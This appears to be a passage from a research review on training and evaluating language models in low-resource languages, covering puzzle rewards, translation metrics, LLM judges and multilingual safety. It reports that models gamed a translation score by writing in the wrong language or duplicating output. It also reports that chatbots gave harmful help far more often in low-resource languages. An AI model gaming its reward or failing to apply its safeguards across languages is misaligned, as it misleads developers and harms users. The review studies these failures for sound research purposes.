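If all eight answers are wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. This is more likely in a language the model knows poorly. Dobler and colleagues therefore started with the easiest version of each puzzle and made it harder only when the model got more than 70% of recent attempts right.

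The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, on new examples of the puzzle types used in training.

| Tested in | Trained in English | Trained in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 |

A model can learn most of what it needs for French puzzles from English ones, but for Swahili and Telugu, training on puzzles in the same language helps much more. On types of puzzle the models had not practised, however, the difference was small, with Swahili training raising Swahili scores by 7.4 points and English training raising them by 5.9. Once the templates are translated into Swahili, a program can generate as many puzzles as needed, so the cost grows very little with the size of the dataset.

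These figures come from models rewarded for reasoning in English, which usually worked better than reasoning in the language of the prompt. The advantage averaged between 1.3 and 4.1 points, depending on the model, and was larger in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. A Swahili speaker may therefore get a better answer but be unable to follow the reasoning behind it.

Training on puzzles also damaged some abilities. Three already post-trained Qwen3 models lost 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics, even when tested in the training language, while their scores on easy mathematics rose slightly. Training on English prompts mostly avoided this loss. Qwen3 models also got much worse at puzzles containing English text after training in Swahili or Telugu. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used no penalty for moving away from the original model, so some of these losses may be avoidable.

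### Loopholes in a translation score

Translation is harder to check than a puzzle because a sentence can have many good translations. Software can estimate quality by comparing a translation with its source, without a human reference translation. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used scores from one such program, MetricX, as a reward. The scores range from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

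MetricX doesn't check which language the translation is in. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, but a fluent Korean translation scored −2.36, close to perfect, and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A model in training tries many answers and repeats those that score well, so it soon finds such flaws in the metric. One very small model learned to write its translation twice, and MetricX treated the second copy as a human reference and gave a high score for matching it.

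The researchers' method, WALAR, adds two checks:

$$R = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the translation is in the wrong language}\\ q + 20\,a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the MetricX score and $a$ measures how well the words match. The language check uses GlotLID, the classifier that sorted the pages of FineWeb2. To calculate $a$, another model finds pairs of words with similar meanings. If the source has $m$ words, the translation has $n$ and the model finds $k$ pairs, then

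$$a = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

For a ten-word sentence with a ten-word translation and eight pairs, $a$ is 0.8. If the translation adds five invented words, $a$ falls to 0.64 and the reward drops by 3.2 points. Leaving words out also lowers $a$, because it removes pairs.

The next table shows what LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, did under each reward. The human translations averaged 62 tokens.

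| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and the language check | 4.0% | 79 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65 |

With all three parts, translation improved on average across 1,414 language pairs. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's translations from English into Kannada in 51% of cases and the original's in 10%, and rated the two equal in the rest. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translations in 42% of cases and the original's in 24%.

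Liu and colleagues describe the method as using only monolingual text, which is true of the training sentences. Those sentences came from a little over 20 languages, most of them large. Swahili and Kannada appeared only as languages to translate into, so the experiment used no raw text in either language. The researchers also used human translations to help choose which language pairs to train on and how much weight to give the word check. Without a small set of such translations, a developer would find it harder to notice a new loophole.

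### What a program can't check

WALAR needed three checks for translation, even though the source text determines most of what a good answer contains. Advice is harder to check because the request determines much less of the answer. If a Swahili speaker asks how to tell an elderly father that he should stop driving, a program can confirm that the answer is in Swahili and under 200 words, but not that it is kind or that the father would listen.

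Developers could reward something measurable that often accompanies tact. For example, a program can easily detect *shikamoo*, a respectful Swahili greeting to an elder. But a model rewarded for using the word might say it to everyone, including children. LLaMAX similarly learned to write in the wrong language when that raised its score. More rules would prevent some of these errors, but someone who knows the language would have to notice each one.

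Values raise a further difficulty, because speakers may disagree about the right answer. One family may expect the eldest son to make a decision, while another may think the father should. A program can calculate a puzzle's solution, but for questions about values the developer has to decide whose judgement to reward. Dobler and colleagues limited their study to mathematics, logic and puzzles for which such a program exists. Samuel and colleagues trained on open-ended requests, but their reward came from a model that compared Norwegian responses with an English answer.

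## Whether LLM judges can stand in for native speakers

Most of the substitutes described so far depend on an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person. ChatGPT ranked the responses in *Okapi*, reward models chose the training pairs in *CroCo*, and GPT-4 supplied many of the win rates. If a judge is weak in a language, developers may train a model on wrong labels and then get a good score from another judge with the same weakness.

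An LLM judge can pick the wrong response in a pair or score on different scales in different languages. Researchers can use translated data to check for both problems, but to find out whether the judge's choices match native speakers' preferences, they have to ask native speakers.

### Translated pairs with a known winner

The reward model in *CroCo* did well on the benchmark from *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which is a translation of RewardBench, an English benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The team used Google Translate to translate it into 23 languages, had people check the translations, and removed items that only make sense in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". About 2,870 items per language remained, covering chat, safety and reasoning.

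Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish compared the two responses in a sample of items. They agreed with the original English label 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% of the time after the team refined the data. The higher figures aren't an independent measure, because the researchers had discussed disagreements with the annotators and updated labels.

Every judge was less accurate outside English. General language models prompted to choose the better response lost 3% on average and 6% at most. Trained reward models, and implicit rewards from DPO-trained models, lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% in the worst cases. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, scored between 81.9% in Persian and 85.2% in French. One 13-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, compared with 50% for random guessing.

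Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation program, accuracy dropped by another 1% to 3%, so a judge might do somewhat better on text people wrote in the language.

The benchmark does not include Bengali, Swahili, Somali, Telugu or Kannada. All of its languages are in class 3 or higher of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, except one of the two written forms of Chinese. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) includes Bengali and Kazakh in a similar benchmark for judges that compare answers about images. GPT-5 picked the right answer 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in both Bengali and Kazakh. The accuracy of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, ranged from 51.9% in Kazakh to 58.7% in Greek.

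GPT-5's result is encouraging, but Gemini had translated both answers in every pair. A judge could therefore do well by comparing their content, even if it can't tell natural Kazakh from clumsy Kazakh.

### Higher scores for the same answer

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used the same translated data but showed judges one response at a time, in English and 22 other languages, and compared the scores. Since the content was the same in every language, the average score should have been about the same. They used the rejected responses because scores for the preferred ones bunch near the top of the scale.

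Four of the judges were general or specialised language models (Aya Expanse, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and M-Prometheus), which gave scores from 1 to 5 after instructions in the language of the response. The other four were trained reward models. Their scores have no fixed range, so the researchers standardised them. These are the averages for eight of the languages:

| Language | Prompted judges, 1 to 5 | Reward models, standardised |
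|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The same answers scored half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian. Languages with less text online generally got higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81. Indonesian is an exception, with one of the lowest reward scores despite being in class 3.

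Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on safety questions and difficult chat questions. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.55 to 0.63 points for the first and 0.71 to 1.28 for the second. They call these frontier judges, but they didn't test the much stronger models that exist.

The researchers suspect that LLM judges score unfamiliar text more leniently. They measured unfamiliarity by adding up the negative log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, using the language model underlying each reward model. With one Llama-based model, the total averaged 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English. Across languages, higher totals were associated with higher rewards. Within a single language, though, three of the four reward models tended to give lower scores to less predictable chat answers, so unfamiliarity explains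 only part of the shift in scores.

One weakness of the study is that the paper describes its translations as the work of professionals, but Gureja and colleagues made them with Google Translate. Machine translation would normally make a response worse, so the higher scores in Hindi are more surprising. But all of these responses had lost in English, and a translation that makes a response's main fault less noticeable could raise its score.

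### When a shift matters

Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points to everything in Hindi and scores a better and a worse answer to the same question as follows:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Worse answer | 3.0 | 3.5 |

In each language, the better answer leads by 0.4 points. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores without the shift and $b$ is the shift for the language, then

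$$(s_A + b) - (s_B + b) = s_A - s_B$$

The shift doesn't change which pairs a developer gets when using the judge to pick a winner and a loser among Hindi answers. It also doesn't affect the Norwegian training method described earlier, which compares each score with the average for eight responses to the same prompt, as long as all eight are in the same language.

If the developer keeps every answer that scores above 3.2, the worse answer is removed in English but kept in Hindi. If the developer compares answers across languages, the worse Hindi answer (3.5) beats the better English one (3.4). In training that rewards high scores, a model could gain half a point by switching to Hindi. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model to test it.

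In one real case, a reward model scored two answers to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both English and Ukrainian, it ranked the answer that challenged the premise above the one that accepted it. But the lower-ranked answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the Ukrainian version passed a filter that rejected the English one. With one threshold for all languages, set at the median score, this reward model accepted 23% of the English safety responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Across the four reward models, the gap between the most and least accepted language averaged 20 percentage points on reasoning and 43 on difficult chat questions.

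The simplest correction is to subtract each language's average shift, which is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each. It cut the acceptance gap by 60.9% on average, from 33.4 points to 11.6. The correction requires software to identify the language, but people often mix languages. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard program labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the English threshold, 75% of the mixed prompts passed instead of the intended 50%.

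Languages also differ by more than a constant shift. After the correction, 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores came from particular items scoring differently in particular languages, which can change which response in a pair scores higher. The paper describes ranking accuracy as uniformly high, but one reward model in its results ranked 97% of English chat pairs correctly and only 56% of Hebrew ones.

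### GPT-4 and native speakers in ten Indian languages

Translated benchmarks test a judge against labels from the English originals. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM judge's evaluations directly with people's. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts in each of ten Indian languages, including Bengali, Kannada and Telugu. In each language, five prompts were about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Telugu prompt is about why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

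The researchers collected answers from 30 models. Both people and GPT-4 compared 21,690 pairs of answers, choosing the better one or declaring a tie, and scored 2,880 single answers for language, quality and invented facts. Three speakers judged each item, for a total of about 90,000 human judgements. The speakers worked on smartphones for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities.

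The table shows annotator agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which has the same zero point and maximum as the kappa for HelpSteer3-Preference.

| Task | Prompts | Among speakers | Speakers and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | All | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| | Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| | Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one answer | All | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| | Health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
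| | Cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When GPT-4 compared answers about health and finance, it agreed with the speakers almost as much as they agreed with one another. It did much worse when it scored single answers, especially on cultural prompts. These figures probably overstate GPT-4's performance slightly, because the last column measures its agreement with the speakers' combined verdict, which is less noisy than one person's, while the column before it measures agreement between individual speakers.

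Agreement was higher on which models were best overall. Watts and colleagues ranked the models once by the speakers' comparisons and once by GPT-4's, and measured the match with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

The average was 0.76, so if there were no ties, the two rankings put about 88% of pairs in the same order. Averaging over many answers removes random mistakes but not a systematic preference. GPT-4 ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher on average than the speakers did, the largest increase for any of the 11 models.

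GPT-4 also declared fewer ties. When speakers found invented facts in both answers, they picked a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. The paid annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference could remove such a pair from the dataset, but with a judge like GPT-4, the pair would usually become a training example. The researchers also found that GPT-4 was worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes, the kind of error for which local speakers are most needed.

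### The case for using judges anyway

Human judgements are an imperfect standard. In Hindi and Kannada, the speakers agreed with GPT-4 at least as well as they agreed with one another. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 and the speakers each kept to their original verdicts more than 90% of the time. Both favoured longer answers, the speakers slightly more than GPT-4.

LLM judges are also cheap. At the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a judge could read a 2,000-token comparison for 1 cent. Karya's workers received 10 rupees, about 12 US cents, for each judgement, which took roughly five minutes. That is far below the $2.50 in the earlier example of paid annotation, and all 90,000 judgements would have cost about $11,000. Using an LLM judge also avoids having to recruit annotators, which is harder than paying them in a language where few are available.

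Some results from judges newer than GPT-4 are better. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, compared the average score from three LLM judges with the average from three people on 100 items in low-resource languages. The correlation was 0.78, about the same as in better-resourced languages. This is good evidence that a panel of recent judges can reproduce people's ratings, at least for the qualities the benchmark tests.

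A correlation doesn't show whether judges score consistently higher or lower than people, but *M-GATE* also reports the average difference between their scores. The judges matched people in the low-resource group and scored about 0.3 points lower than people did in the other two groups. Relative to people, the judges were therefore more generous in low-resource languages, by an amount close to the shift that Zhou and colleagues found. However, different people rated the different languages, and some may have been stricter than others.

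Other recent comparisons are less favourable. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested LLM judges on Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The rank correlation between the judges' scores and native speakers' scores was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of the language, though the last result could be due to chance. The speakers' average scores ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, but the judges' ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, so the judges made good and bad models look more alike. For correctness of the language, the judges ranked the old GPT-2 above an 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT model that the speakers preferred.

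LLM judges can also be stricter than people. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages, including Somali and Amharic, mostly gave a language tutor's answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. This is compatible with the shift across languages, because a judge can be more lenient in Somali than in English and still be stricter than Somali speakers.

Because these results differ, it is risky to assume that a judge tested in one language will work in another, or that a judge good at checking grammar can also recognise natural wording.

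### Where researchers skip the check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews how researchers have used LLM judges in papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, only 33 used them to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings. Nineteen of these covered at least one language in classes 0 to 3, and only 13 covered one below class 3. None included an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages included were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

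Twenty-six of the papers used a GPT model as a judge, and ten used only GPT models. Twenty-three papers compared their judges with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not necessarily in every language they judged. For example, one team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against people only in English, where the check was least needed. Eight papers neither made such a comparison nor tested the judge's consistency. Three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages, including one on Nepali and one on Yoruba.

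The review recommends testing the judge in every language where researchers use it, by having people evaluate at least a small subset and measuring the statistical uncertainty. Researchers should also report who those people were and how well they knew the language and the subject. Where reference answers exist, the review advises keeping older automatic measures such as chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters, because they can catch an answer in the wrong language variety. It also treats knowing a language and knowing its culture as separate abilities that need separate tests.

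### How many native judgements are enough

The review doesn't set a minimum number of items, but recent studies show how much can be learned from about 100. In *M-GATE*, 100 items gave a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.86 around the correlation of 0.78, narrow enough to rule out a useless judge. The significance levels in the Bashkir study imply a sample of similar size. With that many items, the interval around its weakest correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.35, so the judges' scores for language correctness were at best a weak guide to the speakers' scores. Halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many items.

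A reasonable starting point would be 100 items per language, each judged by three speakers. At five minutes per judgement, that takes 25 hours per language, or $375 at the $15 an hour used earlier. Using three speakers makes it possible to measure how well they agree with each other, which affects how to interpret the LLM judge's score. A kappa of 0.5 between the judge and the speakers is good if the speakers only reach 0.54 among themselves, but poor if they reach 0.8.

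The items should be the kind the judge will be used on. If it will label preference pairs, speakers should compare pairs, including close ones, and write some of the prompts themselves. A developer who wants to filter by score also needs speakers to rate single answers, since GPT-4 was much worse at that task in the Indian study. Asking about content and wording separately, as the Basque voting site did, would show whether the judge is reliable on either one. If it is reliable on content, it could rank answers on that while speakers spend their limited hours on wording.

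## Safety and cultural norms in languages without preference data

Developers teach chatbots to refuse some requests and to avoid abusive language, mostly with English examples. This training can fail in different ways in other languages. Suppose someone in Ghana asks a chatbot, in Twi, to help forge a land title. If the chatbot repeats the question or answers with unrelated text, it doesn't understand Twi well enough. If it helps in fluent Twi but would refuse in English, it isn't applying a norm it already has.

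A chatbot can also understand a language, behave as it would in English, and still get the answer wrong. If someone asks in Urdu how to look after an ageing father, it might recommend a care home as the obvious choice. English-speaking annotators may have preferred that answer, but some Urdu-speaking families would find it offensive. More Twi text could help a model understand Twi, and developers may be able to extend a refusal from English to other languages. Only the cultural mistake necessarily needs local judgement to correct, because English data can't show which advice about ageing parents Urdu speakers would accept.

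### Less toxic text in 17 languages

An early result suggested that English training might be enough. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) trained models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. It tested the models in 17 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Indonesian, with prompts likely to draw out toxic text. The models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and software scored their toxicity. mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before DPO and 3.9% after.

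Larger models improved less. The rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya 23. Li and colleagues think this is because they adjusted less than 2% of these models' parameters but all of mGPT's.

They also found neurons that respond to toxic prompts in several languages and make toxic words in several languages more probable. English DPO makes these neurons less active, which reduces toxicity in the other languages too. Toxicity fell more in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English translations. In mGPT, it fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

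None of the 17 languages has as little data as Twi. Avoiding a toxic continuation is also easier than refusing a request, because a model can avoid one just by changing the subject, but it has to recognise what the person is asking for to refuse.

### Harmful requests in Hausa and French

Refusals turned out to be less reliable. *All Languages Matter* (2023) had already found that all four models it tested gave unsafe responses more often in other languages than in English. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, compared GPT-4's responses to the same harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. They sorted the responses into harmful ones, harmless refusals and irrelevant ones, and calculated two rates:

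$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}$$

The "following rate" measures how often the model understood the request, and the "harmful rate" measures how often it then failed to refuse. In the high-resource languages, including French and Turkish, the harmful rate was at most 2% and the following rate at least 98%. In the low-resource ones, the harmful rate was 25–38% and the following rate 65–82%.

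In Hausa, for example, 76% of the responses were relevant, and 32% of those were harmful. So about 24% of all responses were harmful, and another 24% were irrelevant, which suggests that GPT-4 misunderstood those requests. However, a translation program produced the requests, so some irrelevant responses may have been due to bad translations.

To find the cause, Shen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on English safety data they had translated into other languages. They compared five high-resource languages, including English, with five low-resource ones.

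| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The paper's printed reductions for the high-resource languages are larger than these rates imply, apparently because the later rates were subtracted from 80.4%, the starting rate for the low-resource languages. Even with the correct differences, training helped the high-resource languages about twice as much as the low-resource ones, or more.

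Shen and colleagues trace the weakness to pretraining, where the model saw little text in the low-resource languages. That is plausible, but the experiment allows other explanations. Reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model more harmful in both language groups, so that stage seems to have gone wrong regardless of language. The translated training data probably contained more errors in Hausa than in French. The base model also gave relevant responses to only 33% of requests in the high-resource languages and 25% in the low-resource ones, so it was a poor model for studying refusals in any language. A more direct test would vary the amount of pretraining text in one language and keep the safety training the same.

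The toxicity results fit the same explanation, though. Li and colleagues found that English training transferred best to languages the model could match with English, and a model learns most of that matching in pretraining.

### Refusing in the right language

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tests how well refusals transfer between 12 European languages. Six of them, including English, German and Spanish, are high-resource. The other six are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which have less data but far more than most of the world's languages.

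The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused most harmful requests, so that any refusals after training would come from the new data. They generated preference pairs in which the preferred response refused the request and the rejected one complied. Each language had 2,889 pairs for DPO and 1,400 test requests. The table shows the averages for the six lower-resource languages.

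| Languages in the training data | Unsafe responses, 8 billion parameters | Responses in the right language, 8 billion | Unsafe responses, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 58.99% | 84.4% | 68.69% |
| English | 3.29% | 47.3% | 9.06% |
| The six high-resource languages | 3.85% | 69.3% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 2.89% | 69.9% | 2.86% |
| All 12 | 5.98% | 70.3% | 0.77% |

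After training only on English pairs, the larger model gave unsafe responses 9.06% of the time in the lower-resource languages, and 19.8% of the time in Slovenian alone. After training on all 12 languages, the rate across the lower-resource languages was 0.77%. But the 12-language set also had 12 times as many pairs, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. Training on equal numbers of pairs would separate the two effects.

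After English training, fewer than half of the smaller model's responses were in the language of the request, and in Slovak only 23.4% were (third column). The larger model nearly always answered in the right language. The smaller model's safety results are therefore misleading when they seem to show the opposite, with fewer unsafe responses after English training than after training on all 12 languages.

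A refusal in English is better than harmful help, but a Latvian speaker who mentions suicide needs a reply they can read. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe responses to less than 2% of requests in every language. However, it almost always refused with the same English sentence, and most of its responses to requests in other languages were in the wrong language. A test that measured only safety would rank it above a model that explained its refusals in Latvian but gave slightly more unsafe responses.

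Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time and report better transfer between related languages, most clearly between Spanish and Portuguese. Training on Spanish left 1.9% of Portuguese responses unsafe, and training on Portuguese left 2.1% of Spanish responses unsafe, with almost all responses in the right language. Training on English left only 0.4% unsafe in both languages. The rates for Polish and Czech were also fairly low, but only about a quarter of the responses were in the right language, so this pair is weaker evidence of transfer. For a developer working on a small language, a related language may not be a better source of refusals than English.

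Learning to refuse also made the models' answers to harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, less correct, according to an LLM judge. The models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed. In the lower-resource languages, the larger model's average rating from the judge fell from 4.15 out of 5 to 3.31 after training on all 12 languages. The smaller model's rating fell from 2.05 to 1.71 after the same training, and to 1.14 when it was trained on English alone.

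The training data was synthetic, and some of its rejected responses were not dangerous. In a manual check of 100 pairs per language, every preferred response was a valid refusal, but only 57 of the rejected German responses were dangerous, compared with 96 of the Polish ones. A German pair could contain two safe responses, which would teach the model little about when to refuse.

### Using a model's English behaviour to train it in other languages

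A model that already refuses a request in English may be able to supervise itself in another language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no example responses. It uses two copies of one model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that learns from it. For a harmful request in Bengali, the student receives only the Bengali text, while the teacher also receives the request in English and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.

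In the version that did best with Llama 3, the student writes a response. At each token, both copies assign probabilities to every possible next token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. For a response $y$ with $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_{\mathrm{student}}(\cdot \mid x_\ell, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_\ell, x_{\mathrm{en}}, c, y_{<t})\Big)$$

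Here $x_\ell$ is the Bengali request, $x_{\mathrm{en}}$ the English one, $c$ the instruction and $y_{<t}$ the response so far. As before, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now between the two copies' probabilities.

The weight $w_t$ makes some tokens count more than others. It is the teacher's certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the probability that the student gives to all tokens other than the teacher's most probable one. Qin and colleagues then rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the response. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 at the token where a refusal would begin, and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight before rescaling is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At a later token, where the teacher is just as certain but the student already gives the teacher's most probable token a probability of 0.95, the weight is only 0.9 × 0.05 =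 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the places where the student is likely to answer and the teacher would refuse.

Qin and colleagues took their training requests from the dataset built for *All Languages Matter*, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested ten languages. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or invalid, and the researchers counted both unsafe and invalid responses as failures. These are the failure rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one of the two safety tests:

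| Language | In the training data? | Before | DPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 53.3% | 4.1% |
| Average of ten languages | | 21.2% | 8.4% | 2.0% |

DPO did about as well as self-distillation in Bengali, Korean and Javanese, but in Swahili it left more than half of the responses unsafe or invalid. Self-distillation almost eliminated those failures without any Swahili training data. It also kept Llama 3's average score on a multilingual knowledge test at 48.2%, while DPO lowered it to 41.5%.

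The method worked much less well with Qwen3, another 8-billion-parameter model. Its failure rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to 63.8% at best. Of that 63.8%, 57.1 percentage points were invalid responses and only 6.7 were unsafe. Qin and colleagues found that the model had reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a valid answer in Swahili. More safety training would probably not help much, because the model first needs to learn more Swahili.

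Self-distillation also saves money. Qin and colleagues estimate that generating responses for DPO cost $1,200, while their method needs only the requests, in English and the other language. The requests must be translated well, and the model must already behave safely in English. When the researchers used Chinese as the source language with Qwen3, the results were only slightly worse.

Because the teacher reasons in English, it passes on norms the model already follows in English. This is useful when a model refuses to help with forgery in English but not in Javanese. It won't teach the model about an insult that only Javanese speakers recognise, or stop it from giving advice they would find disrespectful.

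### Looking for the refusal signal inside models

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote them to fit local life while keeping the harmful intent.

The researchers measured what happened inside the models before they answered. For a set of prompts $X$, let $\mu(X)$ be the average of the model's activations at the last token. The English refusal direction is the difference between harmful and safe prompts:

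$$r_{\mathrm{en}} = \mu(\text{harmful English}) - \mu(\text{safe English})$$

They calculated the same difference for each African language, $r_\ell$, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

$$\text{retained share} = 100\% \times \frac{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}}$$

The share would be 100% if harmful Hausa prompts changed the activations exactly as harmful English ones do. In the published results for Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, it was below 10%, and often negative, for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Rewriting the prompts to reflect local life made little difference to most of these figures.

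A model can separate harmful prompts from safe ones in a language even when the retained share is low. Suppose a model had only two activations, with an English direction of (10, 0) and a Hausa direction of (0.5, 9). The retained share would be 5%, but the model would separate harmful Hausa prompts from safe ones almost as strongly as it does in English. The separation would be along a different direction, which may or may not lead to a refusal.

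Native speakers therefore also read the models' responses. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had understood the request and failed to refuse. A Qwen model adapted to African languages often copied Twi prompts or inserted Bible verses, possibly because so much online text in small languages is scripture. In Amharic, several models produced broken text. The Twi and Amharic responses look more like failures to understand the language, which a refusal rate alone wouldn't distinguish from the Swahili case.

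Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Showing that the missing signal causes the unsafe answers would require changing the activations and checking whether the model then refuses, which they leave to future work. Models also split Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the measurements. The models had no safety training in any African language, so the study had no low-resource language with such training for comparison. Li and colleagues did intervene on the neurons they studied, which makes their account of transfer stronger, but their results cover only toxicity and better-resourced languages.

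The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. The experiments show that 7- to 8-billion-parameter models represent harmful requests very differently in English and in these four languages, but not that refusals can't transfer. The large improvement in Swahili under self-distillation suggests that they sometimes can, at least in Llama 3.

### An Urdu benchmark edited by native speakers

Most of these tests began as English prompts. To find out what translation misses, Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) adapted three English benchmarks, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, for Urdu speakers in Pakistan in their paper *Pak3H*. Urdu has over 230 million speakers but very little data of this kind.

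Six Pakistani students, all native Urdu speakers fluent in English, sorted the items into three groups: those that only needed translating, those that needed adapting and those that made no sense in Pakistan. In a pilot, they disagreed about a question on exchanging dollars during a trip to France and Denmark. Some thought changing money was familiar enough everywhere, while others found the situation too Western. In the final sorting, raw agreement ranged from 69% on the honesty questions to 91% on the helpfulness tasks.

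About 85% of the 17,846 items only needed translating. For most of the rest, an annotator replaced names, laws and customs with Pakistani ones, and a second annotator checked the result. For example, John became Ali, and American driving rules became local ones. Software then translated everything, and the annotators edited the Urdu, checking their word choices against the government's official dictionary.

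Hashmat and colleagues compared how often a judge model preferred a chatbot's answer to a reference answer in English and in Urdu. The table shows how many percentage points lower this win rate was in Urdu.

| Model | Items that only needed translating | Adapted items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 5.9 | 14.1 |

All three models did worse in Urdu even on culturally neutral tasks, so culture can't explain the whole gap. The additional drop on culturally adapted items is large only for Llama. There are just 335 such items, so the differences for the other two models could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini also judged all three models, and it may be less reliable in Urdu. On the honesty benchmark, the share of its own answers rated truthful fell from 88% in English to 74% in Urdu.

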